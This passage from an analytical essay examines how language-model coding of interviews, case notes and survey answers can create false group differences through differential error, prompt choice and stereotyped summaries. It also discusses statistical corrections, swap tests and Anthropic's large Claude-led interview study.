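Ashwin and colleagues suggest that language models have biases from their training data, which contains little about people like those interviewed. Their small classifiers learned only from the coded interviews. That explanation is plausible, but the classifiers also had many more examples. They could learn from nearly 600 coded interviews how rare each code was and how the sociologists handled borderline answers, while the language models had four examples per code.

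Some of those examples also didn't fit refugees' circumstances. The prompt illustrated a high ability to help with a parent saving for science summer camps and a parent encouraging activities that would improve a college application. A refugee who sells part of her food ration to pay a tutor is making a comparable effort, but her answer would not resemble these examples. Some of the bias may therefore have come from the prompts.

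In 2023, the researchers concluded that training a small model was "probably preferable" to using a language model. The journal version, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), which lists Llama 3 among its keywords, says only that training a small model "may be preferable".

### How unequal errors create a difference

Differential error can produce a gap between groups that are really the same. Its size depends on the model's sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and its specificity, the share of records without the theme that the model correctly codes "no". The rate that the model reports is:

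observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first part of the sum is the true cases that the model finds, and the rest is false alarms. Suppose that 30% of refugees and 30% of their neighbours, the hosts, mention money worries, and that the model finds 80% of these cases in both groups. But refugees also talk about shortages of food and space, which the model sometimes mistakes for money worries, so its specificity is 0.95 for hosts and 0.80 for refugees:

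hosts: 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.275

refugees: 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.380

The model's coding gives 27.5% and 38%, a gap of 10.5 percentage points where none exists. With 100 interviews in each group, a gap of this size would not be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.11). With 1,000 in each, p would be below 0.000001. Adding records reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct the coding error, so the false gap looks more convincing.

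If sensitivity and specificity were the same in both groups, the model could not create a gap on average, but it would shrink a real one. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7.5. By the same formula, models tend to overcount rare codes. If a code truly applied in 2% of cases, a model with these error rates would assign it in 6.5%, and three quarters of its "yes" codes would be wrong.

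High overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patients, half of whom took a drug that multiplied the odds of a bad reaction by about 2.7. A coder who made random mistakes in 15% of the records would have produced an estimate of about 1.9. Another coder was right 93.6% of the time but missed a quarter of the reactions among treated patients and 1% of those among untreated patients. That coder's estimate was about 1.4, further from the truth despite the higher accuracy. Reversing the pattern, so that the coder mostly missed reactions in untreated patients, gave an estimate of about 4.2.

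The overall average can be correct even when the comparison between groups is wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows algebraically that opposite errors in two groups of equal size cancel in the overall average but add up in the difference between the groups.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Cox's Bazar comparison with the leading models of 2026. The closest test of differential error is more reassuring than the original study. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT*, had GPT-4o sort 8,479 chat messages into five categories. The messages came from 431 people working on shared tasks in teams of four. Agreement between the model and an expert coder barely differed between men and women, or between racial groups in two of the three tasks. The exception was a negotiation task:

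| Speakers | Kappa, two human coders | Kappa, expert and GPT-4o | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.49 | 0.61 | 1,795 |
| Black | 0.47 | 0.44 | 253 |
| Hispanic | 0.41 | 0.57 | 106 |
| Asian | 0.63 | 0.48 | 176 |

Hao and colleagues argue that GPT-4o was not biased against Black participants, because it agreed with the expert about as well as a second human did. The gap arose because it agreed unusually well with the expert on White participants' messages. This is a fair defence of using the model in place of a second human coder. But if a researcher used it to compare the groups, the coding would still be more reliable for White participants than for Black ones.

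Groups with similar kappas could still differ in their errors, since kappa doesn't distinguish overcounting from undercounting. The researchers did not compare errors by category because some groups had too few messages.

Other recent studies did not test for differences between groups, but they found errors that could easily produce them. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), a model applied several codes more often than the hand-coded sample predicted, even where it had agreed well with human coders in testing. It often coded passages that only discussed a criterion as if the speaker were using it to justify a judgement.

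A reviewer in *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) was broadly satisfied with GPT-5's coding of survey answers but noted that it over-interpreted short, unclear ones. If refugees gave shorter answers than hosts, perhaps because they were wary of the interviewer, this would cause more errors in the coding of refugees' answers.

*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) studies another vulnerable group, survivors of firearm violence. The researchers had a Llama model propose its own codes from interviews, and it produced about 3,000 on average. Grouping these left fewer than 100, but the shorter list was less valid overall and more likely to contain invented or stereotyped codes. Small changes to the prompt or data preparation also greatly affected the quality of the initial codes.

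### Conclusions that change with the model or prompt

When results depend on the prompt, two careful researchers can reach different conclusions from the same interviews. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They tested 2,361 hypotheses across 37 coding tasks from 21 datasets. Like the refugee comparison, each hypothesis concerned whether a code was more common in one group of texts than in another. They tested each one with human codes and then with codes from 18 models, using at least five prompts per task.

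The models' codes led to a different conclusion from the human codes in 31% of cases for the best models and 50% for the smallest, compared with 53% for codes assigned at random. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Where the human codes showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's codes showed one 26% of the time. Where the human codes did show one, GPT-4o's codes missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

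Some of the disagreements that the researchers counted as errors are minor, such as p = 0.06 from the human codes and p = 0.04 from the model's. Errors were most common near the threshold of 0.05 but remained frequent far from it. They occurred even when accuracy was high, and lengthening the prompt or adding examples made little difference.

Baumann and colleagues also found that, for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, someone who wanted to report one could do so by picking a suitable model and prompt. This is less surprising given that 18 models and five prompts allow 90 attempts, and 90 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. They also found that, for 68% of the real differences, some combination of model and prompt could reverse the result, which is harder to dismiss.

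Yang and Wang found similar instability when they repeated two published studies with eight models each. In a trial of a reading programme in 30 American schools, the estimated effect on children's essays was 0.44 standard deviations using human graders' scores, but between 0.19 and 0.35 using the models' scores. The model that agreed best with the graders did not produce the estimate closest to theirs. In a study of Russian state television, human coders had found that officials appeared more often in good economic news than in bad, but coding by two of the eight models gave the opposite result.

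More recent models do better on at least one simple task. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) asked 20 models whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews were all from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was always no. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, made no mistakes when given the reviews one at a time, but labelled 11% to 13% as AI-written when given them in batches of ten. The five newest models, from April and May 2026, labelled no more than 2% as AI-written under any setup.

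Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers publicly commit to a prompt and an analysis, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that nobody can tune the prompt to the model. In the review task and another about food diaries, 49 of 67 false results disappeared on the next model. Some would probably have disappeared on any new attempt, because the threshold for counting a result as false was low. In the food diaries, a result of 53% counted as false when the truth was 50%, although with 100 pairs of diaries it would have to reach 59% to be statistically significant.

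This makes cherry-picking harder, but it can't remove an error that the old and new models share. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that two models using the same codebook often made mistakes on the same documents, which suggests that the codebook may have caused them. If the summer-camp examples led to ChatGPT's errors on the Cox's Bazar interviews, they could lead to errors in its successor too.

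### Correcting the rates with a hand-coded sample

Researchers can correct differential error without knowing what causes it. They hand-code a random sample from each group, work out how far the human codes differ from the model's on average, and add that difference to the model's rate for the whole group. Suppose there are 5,000 interviews with hosts and 5,000 with refugees, and the sociologists code 200 of each. If the samples happen to match the rates in the earlier example exactly, the results are:

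| | Hosts | Refugees |
|---|---|---|
| Model's rate in all 5,000 | 27.5% | 38.0% |
| Human "yes" codes in the 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Model's "yes" codes in the same 200 | 55 | 76 |
| Average human-minus-model difference | +2.5 points | −8.0 points |
| Corrected rate | 30.0% | 30.0% |

The false gap disappears, but it would have remained if the researchers had pooled the two samples and applied one correction to everybody. The average difference would then be −2.75 points, giving corrected figures of 24.75% and 35.25%, still 10.5 points apart.

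A real sample would not match so neatly, and the corrected gap in this example has a margin of error of plus or minus about 7.7 points. With the 400 hand-coded interviews alone, the margin would be about 9.0 points, so the model helps, but mostly with the hosts. For them, combining the model with 200 hand-coded interviews is as informative as hand-coding about 410. For the refugees, whose interviews the model often miscodes, it is only as informative as hand-coding about 207. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take nearly 900 hand-coded interviews from each group.

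Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) generalised this approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Their method gives valid margins of error for averages, regression results and other quantities, however bad the model is. However, the hand-coded records must be a random sample from the same population as the rest, and the model must be independent of them (*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, 2025). Researchers who used 200 interviews to improve their prompt therefore can't use the same 200 to correct the results.

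If the model is poor enough, the corrected estimate can be less precise than an estimate from the hand-coded sample alone. In the example, this would happen if specificity for refugees fell to 0.75. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the model's codes less weight when they are inaccurate. If the weight is zero, the estimate uses only the human codes.

Design-based supervised learning, introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), applies the correction to individual records so that researchers can use them in a regression. In its simplest form, records that haven't been hand-coded keep the model's code, 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". For each hand-coded record, researchers divide the human code minus the model's code by the probability of choosing that record, then add the result to the model's code. If they hand-code 200 of 5,000 interviews, the probability is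 0.04, so a false alarm, where the model coded 1 and the human coded 0, becomes 1 − 1/0.04, or −24. That value is meaningless for a single refugee, but each hand-coded interview represents 25 interviews, and the average over all 5,000 is 30%.

Baumann and colleagues tested this method and a related one. Both greatly reduced false positives, but they also raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected codes. With 1,000 human codes, using those codes alone gave the best balance between false positives and missed differences.

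However, the test by Baumann and colleagues favoured the human codes. They removed texts on which the human coders disagreed and treated the remaining human codes as the truth, so a sample of those codes could be too small but, by definition, could not contain errors.

### When the human coders are wrong

Human coders also make more mistakes for some groups than for others. In the negotiation task, agreement between the two human coders varied across groups at least as much as agreement between the expert and GPT-4o did, though the samples were small.

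*Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) traces many of a model's apparent errors to the people who coded the texts. Human codes departed from the written definition in 96% of the model's apparent false alarms on documents about sustainability, and in 66% of those on Reddit posts. Disagreements also became somewhat more common over the last 200 documents, perhaps because the coders were tired. If a team coded all the host interviews first and all the refugee interviews last, fatigue alone could create a difference between the groups, so coders should work through the interviews in mixed order.

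The choice of coders can also matter. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with the judgements of people from different groups. In one dataset, the model's labels differed from those of Black raters 38% of the time and from those of other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time. This is weak evidence, because none of the study's differences remained significant after allowing for the number of tests. If the pattern is real, though, a model's measured accuracy would depend on whom the researchers hired to check it.

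Correcting a model with biased human codes reproduces their bias. Suppose the sociologists never record a money worry that isn't there, but they notice 90% of the hosts' worries and only 75% of the refugees', because the second translation makes some of them unclear. If the true rate is 30% in both groups, the corrected rates would be 27% for hosts and 22.5% for refugees. Coding more interviews the same way would narrow the margin of error but leave the false gap of 4.5 points.

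The same problem limits what the Cox's Bazar study can show about iQual. The study used the sociologists' codes both to train the classifiers and to evaluate them. If the sociologists consistently misread some refugees, iQual would have learned to do the same and still passed the test for bias, while a language model that read those answers correctly would have been marked wrong. Rohingya speakers could check for this by coding a random subset of the interviews from the original recordings, if those still exist, without using either translation.

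## Social care and child protection case notes: stereotypes from caseworkers and from models

Unlike the Cox's Bazar interviews, which contained refugees' own answers, social care records are usually written by professionals about other people. A stereotype can therefore enter when the caseworker writes the note or when a model processes it. A caseworker may call a father aggressive for a remark that would go unnoticed from a mother, or a model may play down an old woman's illness that the caseworker described in full. The two kinds of bias need separate tests, because a model can accurately summarise a prejudiced note.

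### What caseworkers write down

*Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2022) analysed 9,719 notes on 310 families from an agency in the American Midwest. Most of the notes came from a team that helps parents regain or keep their children. The researchers ran a topic model, settled on 17 topics, and asked caseworkers whether the topic labels fitted.

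Many of the topics described the caseworkers' own work, such as chasing parents by phone, driving children to visits, drawing up medication schedules and going to court with parents. Some of this work was missing from local job descriptions and from an earlier study in which researchers observed meetings and interviewed staff at the same agency. The topics also reflected the constraints on caseworkers. For example, when siblings lived in several foster homes, logistics took up much of the notes. The notes are fairly good evidence on these points because the caseworkers were describing what they did themselves.

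The researchers also tried to measure power, using a list of 1,737 verbs that imply control. In "Sarah demanded some juice", the verb implies that Sarah, a child, has power. Parents scored highest in families with ten or fewer contacts with the agency, and foster parents scored highest in families with more. Agency staff often scored lower than the other adults, which the researchers thought complicated the popular belief that caseworkers hold most of the power.

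Verbs are weak evidence for that conclusion. A mother who "refused to speak" to a caseworker scores as more powerful on this measure, although her refusal may count against her when the agency assesses her. The researchers left judges and lawyers out of the scores because they appeared so rarely, even though the court decides whether a child goes home. Saxena and colleagues acknowledged that their method can't detect structural power and that the notes don't contain the families' own accounts.

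In their next study, *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023), Saxena, Moon and colleagues analysed 12,391 notes on 462 families, this time steering the topic model with lists of words. For risks within families, they supplied "neglect", "violent", "anger", "drug", "criminal" and "behavior". The most prominent topic, which they labelled substance misuse and mental health, had five of those six words as its keywords, so the list may partly explain its prominence. The state also used to send all parents to the same services, including drug and alcohol classes. Under such a policy, a note can mention drug classes even if the parent never took drugs.

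The notes support the study's main argument that the child-welfare system adds to families' risks. One couple missed visits with their son while trying to find stable housing, and the caseworker asked them for paperwork. When another parent reported rodents, the caseworker pressed the landlord to act but then carried out a safety assessment that put the problem on the parent's permanent record. These examples show that such cases occur, but not how common they are.

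Saxena and colleagues advise against using case notes to predict risk. The first investigators know little about a family and record impressions. Some caseworkers describe a child's mood at length, while others record only the appointment. Inexperienced staff may leave out their own mistakes. A risk in a note, such as a child being bullied at school, may have passed by the following month, but a program that only counts risks will not distinguish it from a lasting danger.

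Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, tested models that predict whether a child will return to the parents. A model that used only the topics in 277 families' notes identified 35.7% of the cases in which the child did not return. A model that used parents' scores on a standard questionnaire identified 16.7%, although its overall accuracy was 86.4%. Flagging one family in five at random would identify 20%. The two models' rates match 5 cases out of 14 and 1 out of 6, so the tests may have included very few of these children. The results are too uncertain to show that notes can never predict the outcome, but they give an agency no reason to rely on notes for this purpose.

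### Notes about Black and white families

Field, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, studied a much larger collection, consisting of all 3.1 million contact notes that child protection workers in one unnamed US county wrote between about 2010 and 2020. They looked for words that were unusually common in notes about Black or white families. They then used embeddings to find words with similar meanings that were not skewed toward the same group.

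"Shelter", "housing" and "belt" were more common in notes about Black families, and "heroin", "anxiety" and "therapist" in notes about white families. These differences may reflect why the families came to the county's attention. But "whooped" was also more common in notes about Black children, while "spanked" was not, even though the two words may describe similar events. This doesn't prove that caseworkers had a stereotype, because they often repeat what people tell them without quotation marks, and "whooped" may have been the child's own word.

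Field and colleagues then tested software that agencies might use on such notes. Programs that find people's names could help a caseworker locate a relative to take in a child in an emergency. All four programs missed a larger share of Black people's names than of white people's. In notes on open cases, the weakest found 61% of Black people's first names and 73% of white people's, while the best found 96% and 98%. The programs tended to miss unusual spellings and names that are also ordinary words, such as "Ruby". This differential error comes from the model and would occur even if every caseworker wrote without prejudice.

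The county also used a statistical tool to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. When the researchers added words from earlier notes to a version of this tool, the gap between the shares of Black and white children flagged as high risk fell slightly, from 3.2 to 2.7 percentage points. They concluded that little evidence pointed to increased racial bias.

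The results for the children who had notes are less reassuring. Among those who were not later removed, the share wrongly flagged rose from 32% to 40%, and the gap between Black and white children widened from 2.7 to 6.2 points. The new version missed fewer of the children who were later removed, but it tended to treat the existence of notes as a sign of danger, and a family has notes because the agency has dealt with it before.

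### Telling a stereotype from a true difference

If notes about Black families mention housing problems more often, the families may have worse housing. Caseworkers may also look harder for such problems in their homes, or write them down more readily. A more accurate model can't distinguish between these explanations, because the notes would contain the same words in each case.

As with hospital records and death reports, researchers can start from facts that the caseworker did not supply. They could take families whose homes failed an independent housing inspection and count how often the notes mention the problem for each racial group. If caseworkers mention it more often for Black families, the notes exaggerate the racial gap in housing problems, even if Black families do live in failing homes more often.

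An experiment could isolate caseworkers' influence on case notes. Caseworkers would watch and write up versions of a filmed visit that use the same script but actors of different races. Any consistent difference between the notes on different versions would come from the caseworkers.

Later events are a less reliable check, because the same officials may have influenced them. A model that predicts removals well may only have learned which children officials tend to remove. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found Black children enter foster care more often than white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Baron and colleagues developed ways to estimate such disparities from natural experiments, which can arise when an office assigns cases by rotation. Strict and lenient investigators then receive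 similar families, so differences in their decisions can't come from differences in the families.

### The swap test

It is easier to test a model for stereotypes than a caseworker, because a model can read the same note twice without remembering it. Suppose a social worker has written this invented note:

*Mrs Hall, 84, lives alone. She has diabetes and has fallen twice this month. She cannot wash without help and fusses when carers are late.*

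The test has four steps:

1. Make a copy and change only the words that indicate gender, so that "Mrs" becomes "Mr" and "she" becomes "he".
2. Check that the two versions match in every other respect.
3. Have the model summarise both with the same instructions, several times each, because its output varies by chance.
4. Compare the summaries, then repeat the test on hundreds of notes to see whether the differences lean one way.

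The model might write that Mr Hall "has diabetes, repeated falls and cannot wash unaided", and that Mrs Hall "manages at home with support". One such difference could be chance, but if hundreds of pairs differ in the same way, the gendered words must be the cause, because nothing else in the paired notes differs.

The test can't detect a stereotype in the social worker's wording, because both versions of the note share it. Both say "fusses", even though the social worker might have written that a man "complains" or "has raised concerns". The test also can't detect questions that the social worker never asked. A model could therefore treat both versions identically and still pass on the prejudices in the note.

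Some traits can't be changed in a note by swapping a few words. Changing "Black" to "white" in a child protection note would leave the names, the dialect and the neighbourhood, any of which could influence a model. If researchers changed all of them, they wouldn't know which one mattered. Even gender is hard to swap in a note about a mastectomy. If researchers exclude such notes, the test leaves out some of the cases in which gender matters most.

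### Summaries of 617 care notes

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) applied the swap test to a London council's needs assessments of older people. Rickman excluded some notes, including those about domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, and had Meta's Llama 3 tidy the rest and write the swapped versions. A program kept only the pairs with the same number of sentences and the same word counts, which left 617.

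Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were BART and T5, both from 2019, and small versions of Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024.

Rickman compared how positive the summaries sounded, how often they used words about themes such as health, and how often they used each individual word. Rickman used two programs to score how positive the summaries were, and rejected a third because it gave the male and female versions of the original notes different scores, so it would have added its own bias.

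Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women on any of these measures. BART and T5 showed some differences, and Gemma showed the most:

| In Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Words about physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Words about mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

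The word "text" appears because Gemma often opened a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes" and a man's with the man himself. In a short summary, that opening leaves less room for her illnesses. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Rickman found only 18 diagnoses across all four models that were absent from the original notes, so the models rarely invented illnesses, and the differences came mainly from what Gemma left out about women.

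The difference in health words is small, at about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health. The significance test for these themes probably overstated the certainty, because it treated every word as independent even though the same notes appeared six times at different lengths. But other tests that allowed for repeated notes also showed differences in Gemma's summaries, and Rickman found a similar pattern in about 400 artificial notes.

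Rickman argued that women could receive less care if staff relied on such summaries. That is plausible because councils allocate care by need, but the study included no decisions by care staff. Someone who has met Mrs Hall may not be misled by her summary, but staff deciding which of 50 referrals to visit first have less information to correct it with.

People who interpret a pattern can also introduce a stereotype. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a 2026 article, describes Gemma as turning women's physical problems into "emotional sensitivity and anxiety". But in Rickman's results, Gemma used more mental health words for men. The model that used "emotional" more for women was BART, and it used "anxious" 30 times for men and once for women.

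Google pointed out in Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care* that Gemma was in its third generation by the time of the press coverage, so the study is weak evidence about the models that councils use now. Llama 3's result does not show that it is free of gender bias in general, since Rickman cites other work that found such bias in its summaries of Wikipedia content. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, reports that 15 of the 16 studies that tested for gender bias found it, although studies that find bias may be more likely to be published. A council would need to run the test on its own notes and repeat it after each change of model.

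### How a small shift becomes a theme

A slight difference in wording can look like a discovery when someone searches thousands of summaries for patterns. In Rickman's study, Gemma produced 3,702 summaries for each gender. Assuming no summary used "complex" more than once, the word appeared in 4.5% of the summaries about men and 2.8% of those about women.

Suppose a council uses a model with the same habit to summarise notes on 5,000 men and 5,000 women whose needs are identical. A clustering program then groups the summaries and puts everyone described as complex in one cluster. That cluster would contain about 226 men and 142 women, so 61% of it would be male. The difference between men and women would be highly statistically significant (p ≈ 0.00001), and the council might report that men in its area have more complex needs.

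Reading the cluster would not expose the mistake, because each man in it has a complex history and the women with the same history are in other clusters. Somebody would have to check the original notes for both groups for what the summaries had left out. A hand-coded sample could correct the rates only if the coders worked from the original notes.

Gemma often writes "The text describes" in its summaries, which could create another false theme. Embeddings reflect style as well as content, so a program might put many of these summaries in one cluster. If the summaries were grouped by the word "text", about 65% of them would be about women. An analyst or a language model would probably name the cluster for its content, with something like "managing at home despite health problems". The theme would then seem to describe how older women live, even though the summaries were grouped by their opening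 phrase.

The safest remedy is to look for patterns in the original notes. If the notes are too long for that, the council can apply the swap test to the whole procedure by summarising and clustering both versions of every note. The two versions describe exactly the same needs, so they serve as null data, and both versions of Mrs Hall's note should end up in the same cluster. Some pairs will separate by chance, but if the male versions repeatedly end up in "complex needs" when the female versions do not, the theme is at least partly an artifact.

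### Notes drafted by AI

The caseworker's words are becoming harder to separate from the model's. Many British social workers now use tools that transcribe a conversation with a client and can draft the official record. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Christian charity CARE, says 85 local authorities use these tools, a figure it takes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data. The institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland in 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation.

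One argument for the tools is that they save time. Staff at the Midwestern agency spent about half their time on documentation. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* records Keir Starmer's claim, as British prime minister, that AI could "almost halve" the time social workers spend on paperwork. The social workers interviewed reported saving time and said the tools helped them build relationships with clients, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026).

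Supporters can also argue that transcripts would make the records fuller. A social worker who writes up a visit that evening relies on memory, while a transcript can preserve the client's own words, which the child-welfare notes often lacked. Summaries could also help with old records. Rickman points out that some records span decades, and that people have come to avoidable harm because staff did not know important details in them.

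Research on a different kind of tool gives some support to the argument that software can make decisions fairer. In *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) studied a risk score that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. They found that racial disparities in those decisions fell after the county introduced the score. Saxena and colleagues cite another study in which staff reduced disparities by overriding the same tool. The findings are compatible because the first study compares decisions with and without the tool, while the second compares staff decisions with what the tool alone would have recommended. But the score drew on administrative data, so neither finding shows that AI-written notes are fairer.

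The main objection to AI-drafted notes is that a mistake becomes part of the official record. CARE reports that some records have contained false warnings of suicidal thoughts. A researcher who later counted such warnings would see nothing in the text to show that a machine had made them up. Social workers take full responsibility for checking the drafts, but their views of the tools' accuracy vary significantly, according to an Ada Lovelace Institute finding quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute also called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch".

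Similar tools in medicine may leave out what matters to the patient even when every fact is right. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* (2026) warns that this could further disadvantage people who are already marginalised. For example, a tool might turn "I'm frightened of the stairs" into "reduced mobility", and a search for fear of falling would then miss that person.

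Interviews with social workers can show that the tools save time and sometimes make mistakes, but not whether the records are more accurate than before. To find out, a council could keep recordings of a random sample of visits, with clients' consent. Reviewers would compare each recording with the AI's draft, the social worker's final version, and a note written without AI by a colleague who was also present. They would count omissions and invented details separately for men and women, and for people who speak different dialects. The council should also keep the drafts, so that a researcher who finds "fusses" in the final record can tell whether the social worker or the model chose the word.

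## Anthropic's interviews with 81,000 Claude users

In March 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a study in which its own model, Claude, interviewed people, sorted their answers and picked out quotes. Anthropic says it believes this is the "largest and most multilingual qualitative study" ever conducted. Qualitative research is based on words rather than numbers, and normally on far fewer interviews.

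For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on Claude.ai, its chatbot service, to talk to a version of Claude set up as an interviewer. The results cover 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. About 23,000 of them lived in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, compared with about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and fewer than 500 in Central Asia. Claude interviewed 112,846 people in total, according to *Compacting*, a blog post by benn from the week the results were published. Anthropic discarded about 32,000 of those interviews (29%) as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal".

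In a transcript that one participant posted under the title *what the ai*, the interviewer introduces itself as an AI and estimates that the conversation will take 10 to 15 minutes. Claude asked everyone the same questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. The main question about hopes was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and whether AI could develop in ways contrary to the person's vision or values.

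These were the most common answers. Each person could have one main wish but several concerns:

| Main wish | Share | Concern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Unreliability | 26.7% |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Life management | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Governance | 14.7% |

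"Professional excellence" means handing routine tasks to AI in order to do better work, and "cognitive atrophy" means losing skills by relying on AI. About 11% of respondents had no concerns. When asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards their vision, 81% said yes. Any single step counted, which is a low bar for people who already use a chatbot. Claude also rated the attitude to AI in each interview from 1 to 7, and 67% scored 5 or more. Respondents in South America, Africa and much of Asia were more positive than those in Europe or the United States.

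### From an answer to a category

An office worker in Colombia told Claude that AI made them more efficient at work, and that last Tuesday "it allowed me to cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks". To turn thousands of such answers into percentages, Anthropic used a clustering program to group similar answers and derived its categories from the clusters. Claude then read each interview and chose one category as the person's main wish. It coded concerns, occupation and attitude separately.

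The Colombian's answer could count as professional excellence or as time freedom, which means reclaiming time from work and chores. Which category it falls into depends partly on the interviewer. Many people began by talking about productivity and mentioned family or leisure only after Claude asked what they hoped it would make possible. Anthropic interprets these later answers as what people really wanted. But someone who asks for help with emails and is then asked for a deeper hope may also choose one that sounds admirable. Anthropic could measure the effect of the follow-up question by coding the first reply and the whole interview separately and publishing both results.

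Counting only one main wish per respondent also hides much of what people said. Half of all respondents mentioned saving time as a benefit of AI, but only 11.1% are counted under time freedom. The nine published categories cover 98.9% of respondents, and another 1% had no vision for AI, so almost nobody's main wish fell outside the categories. With 80,000 open-ended interviews, that is probably because the categories are broad or because Claude put unusual answers into the nearest one.

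The figure for a concern can also change with how it is defined. The figure for unreliability is 26.7% when Claude codes the answers to the question about concerns, but 37% when it searches the whole interview for complaints that unreliable AI gets in the way of good decisions, and both may be accurate.

### How well did Claude code the interviews?

The methods appendix, as benn quotes it, calls the classifiers (the prompts Claude used to code the interviews) "hand-validated". In the main article, Anthropic does not report how many interviews people checked or how often they agreed with Claude in any category or language.

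Anthropic's earlier *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports the kind of figures that would help. Three people first agreed on labels for 11 conversations, then labelled 100 more independently. Claude agreed with them 93.9% of the time on whether a conversation was a request to write something, 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and 84.3% on the type of emotional conversation. With 100 conversations, the last figure has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

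Those figures don't apply to the 81,000 interviews, which involved different questions. Kappa or precision and recall would be more useful than plain agreement for rarer concerns, such as existential risk, which worried only 6.7% of respondents.

How agreement varies by language matters most when comparing regions. Surveillance and privacy worried 17% of respondents in Western Europe and 7% in East Asia. If the true rates were equal and there were no false alarms, Claude would have to miss about 59% of the East Asian mentions that it would have caught in Europe. That seems unlikely, so at least part of the difference is probably real. But cognitive atrophy worried 18% of respondents in East Asia and about 16% overall, a gap Claude could produce by missing one mention in ten elsewhere.

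### Hopes and fears in the same person

Anthropic's most distinctive finding is that people who valued a benefit of AI were more likely than others to fear the matching harm. The link was strongest for emotional support, which 16% of respondents mentioned as a benefit, while 12% mentioned emotional dependence as a harm. Since 22% mentioned at least one of the two, about 6% must have mentioned both, compared with the 1.9% expected if the two were unrelated.

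Part of this link could come from the interview, because Claude asked about hopes first and then about developments that would run contrary to them. Anthropic acknowledges this, but argues that the order of the questions would have produced equally strong links for all five pairs of benefits and harms it studied. The links varied in strength, with the pairs occurring together between 1.6 and 3.0 times as often as expected by chance.

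That argument is weaker than it looks, because the question may suggest an obvious answer for only some hopes. Somebody who has just described confiding in a chatbot will easily think of dependence, while no fear comes to mind as readily for somebody who hopes to start a business with AI. The link was weakest for economic hopes and fears.

Long interviews are a less convincing explanation. Suppose half the respondents are talkative and mention every theme three times as often as the other half. Two unrelated themes would then occur together 1.25 times as often as expected by chance, well short of three times. Asking a random half of respondents about their concerns first, without mentioning their vision, would show how much the question contributes.

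### The pilot with 1,250 professionals

Anthropic (2025) had already tested the interviewer on 1,250 people with jobs: 1,000 from a general mix of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. It recruited them through crowdworking platforms, where people sign up for small online tasks, rather than among Claude's users. As in the larger study, the interviews took 10 to 15 minutes, but participants also filled in a survey about their work and behaviour. In the larger study, Claude had to infer people's occupations from what they mentioned.

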